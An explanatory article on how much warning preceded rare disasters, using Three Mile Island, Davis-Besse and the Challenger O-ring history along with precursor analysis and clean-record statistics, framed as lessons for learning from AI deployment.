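# Rare disasters and their warning signs in nuclear power, aerospace and finance, and what they imply for learning from AI deployment

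## What counts as a usable warning

Rare disasters differ widely in how much trouble people could see beforehand. In 1974 a DC-10 airliner crashed near Paris after its cargo door blew open in flight, killing everyone on board. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) reports that DC-10 cargo doors had already blown open twice and that there had been repeated warnings about them. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off because of a fault in its guidance software. The same code had flown on the older Ariane 4 without trouble.

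Safety researchers have studied the run-up to disasters since the 1970s, mostly in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry. They ask how much an operator can learn from normal operation, small faults and near misses before a major loss. Banks and investors face a similar question when they have years of price data with no crash. So do AI developers, who release a system, watch what it does and correct what goes wrong. That approach works only if dangerous faults first appear in a small, repairable form. Seven historical cases and the AI security incidents of 2026 give some evidence on how often that happens. Judging them requires a few definitions, some theory and a fixed standard for warnings, because almost anything can look like a warning after a disaster.

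### Latent conditions, precursors and near misses

A latent condition is a flaw that does no harm until a trigger or combination of events exposes it. For example, a corroded brake pipe on a minibus may hold for years under gentle braking. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998), a treatise by a physician who studied medical accidents, argues that every complex system contains several such flaws at once. Operators treat each flaw as minor because none can cause a failure alone, and the mixture of flaws changes as equipment and staff change. Finding a latent condition is therefore common, and it is weak evidence that a disaster is near.

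A precursor is an event or condition that completes part of the path to an accident, so fewer additional failures are needed to cause it. In the minibus example, the precursors are the leaking pipe and the brake pedal that sinks further than it used to. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) describes a precursor as having "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of something worse.

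The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, counts an equipment fault as a precursor if it raised the probability of damage to the reactor core by at least one in a million. It counts an event such as a loss of outside power if the probability of core damage, given that event, was at least one in a million, though the threshold is higher for some plants. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) states that analysts selected 24 of 165 plant reports in 2024 for closer study and found nine precursors. An inspection finding with no associated plant report revealed a tenth precursor. There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk.

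A near miss is a precursor event that could have ended in serious harm but did not. Corcoran's example is a driver who runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nobody only because no car was coming the other way. In a near miss at the Millstone nuclear plant in the mid-1990s, a steam pipe broke while the workers happened to be at lunch.

Corcoran holds that severe accidents without precursors are rare, and that accidents which seem to come out of the blue are the ones whose precursors nobody recognised. This may well be right, but it depends on how broadly he defines a precursor. His list for one badly corroded reactor includes "time, temperature, and stress", along with small cracks that he marks as "not knowable directly". If ingredients like these count, every accident has precursors and the claim could hardly be false. An operator needs to know, more narrowly, whether a person who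 did not know the outcome could have picked out the sign and acted on it.

### Turner, Perrow and Reason

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner drew on the reports of public inquiries to describe how disasters develop. In the normal state, people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. Then, during an incubation period of months or years, events at odds with those beliefs accumulate, and people either fail to notice them or explain them wrongly. A precipitating event exposes what has built up, the disaster begins, and after the rescue work people revise their beliefs. *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023), a review of Turner's work, lists why he thought people miss or misread these events. Beliefs are rigid, or a smaller "decoy" problem takes up everyone's attention. Organisations brush off complaints from outsiders,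 let their rules fall out of date, and are reluctant to fear the worst.

If Turner is right, an investigator should find many visible signs spread over a long time, and often an outsider who complained. Better listening would then have helped. Normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the design because it has not yet caused a disaster, is a similar explanation. But Turner's evidence has a gap because it came only from disasters. Perrow later made the same criticism of accident investigations in general, which examine the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. If many firms that never have a disaster also ignore complaints for five years, then ignored complaints are poor predictors of disaster.

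Perrow, an American sociologist, expected much less of warning signs. His theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads quickly, with little slack for stopping it. In a system with both, two or more small failures will eventually combine in a way that defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the character of the system, even if it is very rare.

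On Perrow's theory, there are too many warnings. Some are small deviations that set off no alarm, and staff who look at them one at a time find each one trivial. Others are alarms, which staff discount because alarms often sound for nothing, and they may well be right to. Accidents at other sites are warnings too, but an infrequent event seldom repeats itself, and news of it fails to pass from one organisation to another. When Perrow wrote in 1981, American nuclear utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and he found no reasonable system for analysing them. An investigator who follows Perrow should expect to find signs that came before an accident, but not that anyone could have picked them out at the time.

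Perrow's pessimism applies to fewer disasters than it may seem to. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on normal accident theory, excludes the Challenger space shuttle, Bhopal chemical plant, Chernobyl reactor and Exxon Valdez oil tanker disasters from the theory. Designers, managers and workers made large mistakes in each, and Perrow thought all four were clearly avoidable. He also considered ordinary component failures vastly more common than normal accidents. Much of his disagreement with Turner therefore concerns a minority of cases.

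In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) distinguished active failures from latent failures. Active failures are errors and violations by front-line staff that have immediate bad effects. Latent failures are earlier decisions, typically by designers, managers, regulators or maintenance workers, whose damage lies dormant. Several layers of defence stand between a hazard and the harm it could do, and an accident needs a path through all of them at once. Latent failures open many of the gaps, and a local trigger completes the path. For Challenger, the trigger was an unusually cold night. For the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, it included an unusually high tide at an unsuitable dock. Analysts had identified 387 root causes in 180 event reports from the nuclear industry, and by Reason's reckoning operators initiated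 only about 8% of them.

Reason thought it virtually impossible to foresee all the triggers of accidents, but he also thought that people with enough access and knowledge of the system could find latent failures in advance. If so, the best warning may be a flaw that an auditor finds by looking for it, before any incident. Waiting for signs is less reliable, because elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it. Reason also describes feedback about safety as "largely negative, intermittent, often deceptive", whereas feedback about production is quick and clear. He acknowledged that his theory would have no value if investigators could identify latent failures only after a particular accident. Cook is more pessimistic about identifying them in advance, because it is hard to see beforehand how a given flaw might contribute to an accident.

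### Five tests

Turner, Perrow and Reason all allow that something was wrong, and in some sense visible, before most disasters. They disagree about whether anyone could have used it, which has to be settled case by case. The standard used here for settling it is this reference's own, not one taken from a regulator or from these theorists. A sign counts as a usable warning only if it passes all five tests, which the minibus example can illustrate.

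1. It was observable before the loss. The driver feels the pedal sink. If the pipe corrodes behind a panel while the pedal feels normal, the test fails.
2. Someone recorded it. The driver writes it in the defect book. Corcoran notes that Concorde had about half a dozen recorded precursors to its fatal crash, and asks how many takeoffs over runway debris nobody ever wrote down.
3. Someone passed it on to a person able to act. The transport manager reads the defect book. A note that stays in the glovebox fails.
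4. It was readable as danger without hindsight. Any mechanic knows what a sinking pedal means. A faint new squeak, one of twenty noises in an old bus, fails here even if an inquiry later traces it to the brakes.
5. It came early enough for a bearable remedy. A garage replaces the pipe in an afternoon and the school hires a coach for the day. If the pedal first sinks halfway down a steep hill, the sign is clear and useless.

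The fourth test is the hardest to apply fairly. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) warns of hindsight bias, in which people who know that an accident happened often believe that anyone watching should have thought it highly likely. Cook calls this the primary obstacle to accident investigation. The best protection is to give most weight to what people wrote before the loss, such as a memo, a calculation or a complaint, and much less to what an inquiry reconstructed. It also helps to check how often the same sign had appeared elsewhere without a loss following. Even experts can misread some signs, as in what the sociologist John Downer calls an epistemic accident, where a well-founded engineering belief turns out to be false.

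The fifth test involves money as well as time. Perrow recounts that in 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission exempted existing reactors, and those it would license over the next four years, from adding a backup system for shutting down the reaction. It considered the cost prohibitive. Someone who thinks the commission was wrong will call the cost bearable, and no neutral formula can settle the disagreement.

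The tests also conflict. The National Academy of Engineering's committee points out that an organisation with a high reporting threshold may never hear of dangerous events that nobody anticipated. A low threshold can swamp it with false alarms, and staff may come to think the whole system has little value. Recording and passing on more reports makes it harder to recognise any one of them as a sign of danger.

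### What a clean record proves

Sometimes an operator has no warning sign to test, only a clean record, meaning a period of operation without the failure of interest. A clean record is still evidence, and the operator can calculate its strength with elementary probability.

Suppose every trial (a flight, a bus trip, a surgical operation) has the same chance *p* of failing. The chance of getting through one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the largest *p* that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

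(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *p*, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per trial, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A system that fails three times in a thousand would still pass 1,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty, and one that fails once in a thousand would do so about 37% of the time. Over a million later runs, 3,000 failures would be consistent with the bound. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

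*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

The bound is a ceiling and should not be used as a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it out of caution may backfire when the number goes into later calculations. For instance, a new system will look more dangerous than an old one simply because its record is shorter. The three prefer Bayesian estimates, which combine the record with a prior, meaning what one believed beforehand. But priors meant to express ignorance can lead to different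 estimates. After 1,000 clean trials, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of about one in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about one in 2,000. With no failures to count, the estimate depends heavily on prior knowledge, and Winkler and colleagues think it better to state that knowledge openly.

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that operating conditions (the range of loads, inputs and surroundings under which the record was gathered) stay the same. Real records often break both assumptions. A thousand trips by one minibus all depend on the same brake pipe, so they are much weaker evidence about a fleet than single trips by a thousand different buses. A thousand trips on flat roads don't bound the risk of the first steep descent. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems*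 (2007) starts from the premise that no system is dependable under all conditions, so a claim of dependability has to be explicit. Many of Reason's triggers are unusual conditions that an ordinary record includes rarely or never. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence about that software on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 flew a different path.

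## Three Mile Island and the near miss at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators switched off the emergency cooling. They found the leak in time to save the reactor. On 28 March 1979 the same fault occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators responded in the same way, and much of the core melted.

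### How a gauge misled the operators

In reactors of this type, pumps drive water past hot uranium fuel and then through steam generators, where it heats a second circuit, whose steam turns the turbine. The water in the first circuit reaches 500 to 600 degrees Fahrenheit, well above its normal boiling point of 212, but high pressure keeps it from boiling. The mathematician John Kemeny, who chaired the president's inquiry into the accident, compared the circuit to a pressure cooker in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979).

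A tall tank called the pressurizer maintains that pressure. Water fills the lower half, and steam in the upper half acts as a cushion. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve at the top opens, lets some steam out and closes again. If it fails to close, the operators can shut the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

Neither plant had a gauge for the water level in the core. Operators inferred it from the pressurizer, reasoning that the core must be full if the tank above it held enough water. According to Jack Devanney, a writer on nuclear power whose account draws on both official inquiries, pressure and water level always rose and fell together on the training simulator. The simulator stopped if a trainee let the pressurizer fill completely, which would remove the steam cushion, so operators learned never to let that happen.

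The inference fails when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. Steam escapes through the open valve, and the pressure in the whole circuit falls until the water around the fuel starts to boil. The pipe to the pressurizer dips and rises like the trap under a sink, so steam from the core cannot get through it and instead pushes water up into the pressurizer. The gauge then shows a pressurizer that is nearly full while the core is losing water, and an operator who follows the training turns the emergency pumps off.

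### Two plants, one fault

Davis-Besse was a new plant, running at only 9% of full power while the crew brought it into service. At 9:34 p.m. a faulty signal cut off the water to one of its two steam generators. The reactor's cooling water grew hotter, its pressure rose, and the relief valve lifted nine times and then stuck open. The operators shut the reactor down after about two minutes, and the emergency pumps started automatically a minute later. Six minutes into the event, the operators stopped the pumps because the pressurizer was filling up.

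The operators now had a high water level and low pressure, a combination they had never seen in the simulator. After about ten minutes the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, realised that the water in the core was boiling, but he did not know why. At 23 minutes he heard that pressure was rising in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Only a large leak could explain that, so he ordered the block valve shut.

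At Three Mile Island, too, the reactor lost its feedwater, and the relief valve opened and stuck. No instrument showed the operators directly that the valve was open. The pressurizer level went off the top of the scale, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps.

The main difference between the two events was the power level. A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive products in the fuel continue to decay, and the amount of heat depends on the reactor's power level and how long it has been running. Davis-Besse had built up little of this material, whereas Three Mile Island had been running at nearly full power. No one there shut the block valve for more than two hours.

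### Where the warning stopped

Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated the Davis-Besse event. But the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found in 1979 that no one had told the other plants' owners what their operators should do. Davis-Besse's owner made a small change to its procedures, telling operators to check for a leak before stopping the pumps.

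On 1 November 1977, Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, suggested in a memo that the company advise its customers. Frank Walters, who worked in the department responsible for procedures and training, replied that the operators had done the right thing. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, the head of emergency core cooling, argued in a much stronger memo that if the plant had been at full power, it was "quite possible, indeed probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He supplied wording for new instructions and a week later sent revised procedures meant for every Babcock & Wilcox plant.

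Walters's boss, Don Hallman, referred the matter to another manager, Bruce Karrasch. Karrasch later testified that he considered the issues "rather routine" and asked someone on his staff to follow up. No new instructions went out. The President's Commission concluded that Dunn's warning, written 13 months before the accident, could have prevented it.

The NRC also received warnings. In 1977 Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, worked out that a small break at the top of the pressurizer would raise the water level while the pressure fell, which might lead operators to turn off the emergency pumps. His report reached the NRC, where staff wrote a memo about it and filed it. James Creswell, an NRC inspector in Chicago, pressed his superiors about Davis-Besse without success. Only days before the accident, he flew to Washington at his own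 expense and spoke to two of the commissioners, who thought his complaint deserved further consideration.

An even earlier case occurred in August 1974, when a relief valve stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland, which had a Westinghouse reactor. The pressurizer level stayed high as the pressure dropped, but the operators found the fault in about three minutes. A reader's comment on Devanney's article, citing the NRC inquiry led by Mitchell Rogovin (1980), attributes their speed to a control-room indicator of the valve's position. Westinghouse saw no need to inform the NRC.

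A stuck valve by itself was a poor predictor of disaster. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island without a core melting. Dunn's memo was much better evidence, because he saw that the danger came from the stuck valve combined with the operators' response, and that it would be greater at full power. He wrote the memo before the accident, sent it to people who could act, and asked for only a page or so of new instructions. The memo passes all five tests for a usable warning. Creswell's complaint to the commissioners fails the fifth, because it came too late.

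Perrow's theory fits Karrasch's reaction fairly well, since a manager who handles many reports tends to find each one minor, but it fits Dunn's memo less well because Dunn had called the matter "very serious". The President's Commission blamed poor communication within and between organisations, while Devanney blames incentives, arguing that nobody gains by telling a bureaucracy that its procedures are wrong. His account is openly hostile to the regulator, and his view that the NRC would have shelved Creswell's complaint is a guess. Still, Dunn's and Michelson's warnings did reach organisations that could have acted on them, so better communication might not have been enough.

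### Scoring near misses

In 1978 a review group had already urged the NRC to study accident precursors, and in the summer of 1979 the agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program to do so. Rogovin's inquiry then called for systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry. Plants were already legally required to report faults, so the analysts had plenty of material.

They score each event by its conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given that event, and each fault by how much it raised the chance of core damage.

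Analysts work out the probability of damage with an event tree. They start from what happened and branch at each safeguard, according to whether it works or fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path, then add up the results for the paths that end in damage. To take invented numbers, suppose a relief valve has stuck open, the operators have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to shut the block valve in time, and the emergency pumps then have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The path in which both safeguards fail has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

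| Block valve shut in time? | Emergency pumps work? | Core | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Safe | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | Safe | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 |
| No | No | Damaged | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |

The conditional core damage probability is 1 in 1,000, but this assumes the pumps can fail only by breaking down. If the analyst knows that operators have learned to switch them off in this situation, a 1 in 2 chance of failure may be more realistic, which raises the probability of core damage to 1 in 20. Most of the difficulty in this calculation is knowing what to put into the event tree.

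The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the 1977 Davis-Besse event a score of 1 in 1,000. More than 20 other events from before the Three Mile Island accident have higher scores. If such a list had existed in 1978, an engineer working through it from the highest score would have reached Davis-Besse late. The score estimates how close one plant came to core damage on one night. It does not reflect that operators at similar plants had learned the same mistake.

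### The 1982 estimate and its critics

The NRC's *Board Notification* (Purple, 1982) summarized the program's first results for the boards that license reactors. J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka had screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and reviewed 529 of them in detail. They classed 169 as precursors and rated 52 of these as significant, meaning a score of at least 1 in 1,000.

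They then combined the scores to estimate the frequency of severe core damage across the whole industry at between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Purple noted that this was much higher than past studies had suggested, though he expected changes the NRC had already ordered to deal with about 85% of the risk.

Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate. In the preface, a director at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where most of the work took place, asked whether such an accident had been likely to happen once every 4 years or once every 100. The director roughly reckoned that the estimate could be two to three times too low or 10 to 100 times too high.

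The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had set up after Three Mile Island, reviewed the 52 significant events and gave lower scores to all but one of those it re-evaluated. It classed 14 of the 52 as not significant. It also objected to adding the scores of events that had ended safely to the score of an actual accident. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) weighed these criticisms in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*. They were not fully independent, since they worked for the company whose staff had done much of the original study.

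Their main example was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle ignited cables that controlled the emergency cooling. To protect the core, the operators needed either a high-pressure water supply or a way to lower the reactor's pressure and then pump in water at low pressure.

Minarick and Kukielka put the chance of losing the high-pressure supply at 1, of failing to lower the pressure at 0.25, and of the low-pressure pumps failing at 0.1. Failing to lower the pressure contributes 0.25 to the total. Failure of the low-pressure pumps adds 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.075, which makes 0.325, and the remaining branches bring the total to 0.39. The industry body used 0.05, 0.06 and 0.01 in much the same event tree, which gives 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035. Its published total was under 0.0036, so the two estimates differ by a factor of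 more than 100.

Much of the gap comes from the high-pressure supply. One small pump, which normally served the control rods, kept running throughout the fire. Basin and colleagues estimate that opening a single valve would have raised its output to about 225 gallons a minute, and that about 218 would have kept the core covered. The operators never opened the valve. Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, an article for the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, takes the opposite view, arguing that workers saved the core with cable reels that no rule required the warehouse to stock and with pumps that were tested less than safety equipment. They disagree about how much credit to give for actions that people could have taken but had never rehearsed, and operating data can't settle the question.

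Basin and colleagues concluded that the method ranked events reasonably well, but that the industry-wide figure was only an indicator of past performance. Their judgment seems fair for the individual event scores. The critics had less room to dispute the industry-wide figure, because Three Mile Island alone, one core-damage accident in 432 reactor-years, gives a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, which is within the published range. A much lower rate would mean that Three Mile Island was exceptionally bad luck, which is hard to believe given the history of Dunn's memo.

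### Results since 1980

In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) reports an estimate of 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years for 1980 and 1981, less than a tenth of the earlier level. The drop came partly from more reliable systems and added protection. But Sattison warns against reading long-run trends into the reports, because the models and the rules for selecting events kept changing.

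Lochbaum counts 63,005 events and conditions that went through the process from 1969 to 2005, and gives the number above each threshold. The figures make more sense as counts within separate bands, because Sattison's yearly tables already hold more than 300 events above one in a million for 1984 to 1997 alone, while Lochbaum's figure for the whole period is 262. Read as bands, they are:

| Conditional core damage probability | Events in this band | Events in this band or higher |
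|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 262 | 699 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 237 | 437 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 166 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 26 | 34 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Above 1 in 10 | 3 | 3 |

On this reading, about 1.1% of the events passed the lowest threshold. But the count at 1 in 1,000 still looks too low, because the NRC's 2024 list has at least 50 events at that level, not counting Three Mile Island.

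Precursors have become less common. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists 13 in 2017 and 149 in the ten years to 2017, while Hunter reported ten in 2024 and 74 in the ten years to 2024. The agency took an earlier decline as a sign that its oversight was working, but the drop may partly reflect less reporting by plants. They sent in 3,861 event reports in 1981 and 370 in fiscal 2013, a fall that Lochbaum attributes mainly to changes in the reporting rules. Those changes were meant to remove only minor events, so they should have affected the number of precursors less than the number of reports.

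Lochbaum also doubts that the program does any good. He argues that the plant and the industry have already identified the remedies by the time analysts finish scoring an event. The delays have sometimes been long. Analysts did not finish scoring the events of 1982 and 1983 until 1997. The program can still correct the risk models. Basin and colleagues found that a 1979 loss of feedwater at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey followed a sequence missing from the plant's own risk assessment.

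### What the models leave out

The last event to score 1 in 1,000 or more was also at Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers found that cooling water had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel, and that the boric acid in it had eaten deep into the steel. Together with problems in the emergency cooling system, the damage scored 6 in 1,000. Davis-Besse appears seven times on the NRC's list, including once for 1985, when a relief valve again stuck open after a loss of feedwater.

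The corrosion had no score until someone found it. Such long-hidden faults are common. According to the NRC, 99 precursors in the ten years to 2017 involved a degraded condition and no initiating event, and 24% of these had existed for at least ten years. Reason calls such faults latent conditions, and they did not affect the plants' records while they lasted.

A second limit is that analysts can score an event only against accident sequences they have modelled. Basin and colleagues point out that the method cannot detect a sequence that has never happened and that no risk model includes. An unusual event may expose the omission, as at Oyster Creek, but analysts then need a way to model it. In 1990 they listed 53 potentially significant events that they found impractical to analyse or for which they lacked information. Sattison reports that the number had fallen to none by 1997.

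The NRC's plant models have also lacked whole classes of hazard. The agency finished adding earthquakes to all of them only in December 2017, and high winds followed in 2020, so for decades the scores for most faults left out hazards from outside the plant. In 2024 most of the models still lacked internal fires, internal floods, or both, and analysts had to judge those risks from other studies. Browns Ferry, which has the highest score of any event except Three Mile Island, was an internal fire.

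## The space shuttle's O-rings and foam

The warning before Three Mile Island came from another company's plant and got no further than one manager. NASA had much more evidence. Its engineers found damage to the O-rings in the space shuttle's own booster rockets on flight after flight, measured it and discussed it in formal reviews. The agency kept launching until 28 January 1986, when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off and its crew of seven died. In 2003 NASA lost Columbia and another seven astronauts because of foam shedding, a problem it had known about since the shuttle's first flight.

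### The booster joint

Two solid-fuel boosters gave the shuttle most of its thrust at launch. Morton Thiokol made the boosters and shipped each one in segments to Florida, where workers stacked the segments and connected them at three "field joints". A separate joint held the nozzle. In a field joint, the rim of one segment fit into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings, just over a quarter of an inch thick, closed the gap between the steel walls. Workers packed putty in front of the rings to keep burning gas away. At ignition, the rising pressure would squeeze the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

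The joint was designed to keep hot gas from touching the rubber O-rings. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes two ways the gas reached them. Sometimes a jet of gas came through a hole in the putty and eroded a notch in a ring that had already sealed the joint. At other times gas got past a ring before it had sealed, which engineers called blow-by. Blow-by was more dangerous because, as the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly testified, the ring might erode before it could seal.

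Engineers had doubted the backup ring for years. In 1977 Thiokol filled a steel case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing rocket. The company had calculated that the joint would close under pressure, but it opened by as much as 0.052 inches, which could leave the backup ring out of contact with the metal. Thiokol did not expect this to cause serious trouble, but Leon Ray did. He was an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, and he drafted memos in 1978 and 1979 objecting to the design. In the first, he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

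In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once pressure had built up, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters signed a waiver the following March. Several managers still believed the second ring would hold in all but the worst cases.

### Flight by flight

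The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Four of those flights did most to change what managers would accept.

| Launch | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded the first ring in a field joint by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded the first rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Managers accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with a simulated 0.095 inches of erosion had sealed in the laboratory |
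| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far (53°F), gas blew past the first rings in two field joints and heated a second ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but acceptable |
| April 1985 | The first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the second lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

Each decision had a stated reason. After the April 1985 flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the limit of 0.090 inches applied only to a ring that had sealed. He blamed a leak test run at too low a pressure, which had let the putty hide a bad ring. In response, Marshall raised the test pressure for nozzle joints to 200 pounds per square inch. But the air blew holes in the putty, and those holes let hot gas reach the rings. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission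 that they had understood this.

The field joints had already gone through the same change. Inspectors found field-joint damage on one of the first nine flights. After Marshall raised the test pressure for those joints in early 1984, they found it on six of the next fifteen. (The later share is more than half in the Commission's text, but its flight-by-flight table lists six.) Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had been so wrong for the nozzle joint, the field-joint analysis was suspect too.

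The physicist Richard Feynman criticized the reasoning behind the limits in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Officials had cited a "safety factor of three" because gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment. Feynman argued that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

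On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that if the April failure happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be loss of life. On 19 August Thiokol and Marshall managers presented the history of the damage at NASA headquarters and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. In October Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report with "HELP!" and complained that colleagues were obstructing the team working on the seals.

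In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Russell, who had drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that this entry was a mistake.

### Drift or gamble

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On her account, most of the people involved were following NASA's procedures. They noticed a departure from the design, analysed it, found a reason the next flight could tolerate it, and recorded the decision through the proper channels. That decision became the baseline for judging the next departure. By 1985 the managers saw a familiar problem that had become slightly worse, though an outsider would have seen a seal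 burning through. Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance, a term that some critics now apply to AI laboratories.

The rival view is that managers knew the joint could kill a crew and flew anyway. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission blamed managers at both Marshall and Thiokol. In its view they knew how dangerous the joints were, or ought to have known, but did not act promptly or tell senior officials. The 1982 classification stated explicitly that a leak could mean the loss of the crew, but many people higher up never learned this. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known the joint had no reliable backup.

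The two views suggest different remedies. If Vaughan is right, honest and careful people would also have gradually accepted more risk, and the managers needed a limit set in advance that they could not loosen after a safe landing. If the managers were gambling, they would have waived that limit too. The launch constraint was meant to be such a limit, and Mulloy waived it six times.

Vaughan's account fits the record up to early 1985 well. Boisjoly wrote in his July memo that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to fly without fear of failure, which suggests that engineers had shared it. Her account fits the following months less well, because by then one ring had eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum and people at both organizations were warning of the consequences. A manager who kept approving flights after that may still have believed that the joint would hold, but it is hard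 to call that belief innocent.

### Reading the temperature data

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted freezing weather for the next morning. Thiokol at first advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Engineers and managers then argued by telephone for three hours, according to teaching material from the University of Waterloo. Thiokol's managers reversed the advice, though its engineers still objected. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' objections.

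During the discussion, managers looked at the temperatures of the seven flights with field-joint damage, which were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These show no obvious pattern, since gas had damaged the first rings in two field joints at 53°F and in two more at 75°F. But the managers had left out the flights without damage, all of which had launched at 66°F or warmer.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
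|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

This leaves out one flight whose boosters sank at sea before anyone could inspect them. The Commission included it among the warm flights.

A short calculation would have shown that, if temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest of the 23 flights all being among the seven with O-ring damage was about 1 in 250 (7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20).

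This test is slightly unfair because all four cold flights came after Marshall had raised the pressure of the leak test, which itself caused damage. Among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, six had damage, including the four coldest. The same calculation gives 6/15 × 5/14 × 4/13 × 3/12, or about 1 in 90. Without the correction for pressure, it would have given about 1 in 36 in January 1985, right after the 53°F launch. All three figures somewhat overstate the case, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the damage. Still, the pattern was detectable a year before the accident, and it had become stronger by the time of the launch. After the accident, the National Research Council's Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit used the O-ring records as a worked example of trend analysis.

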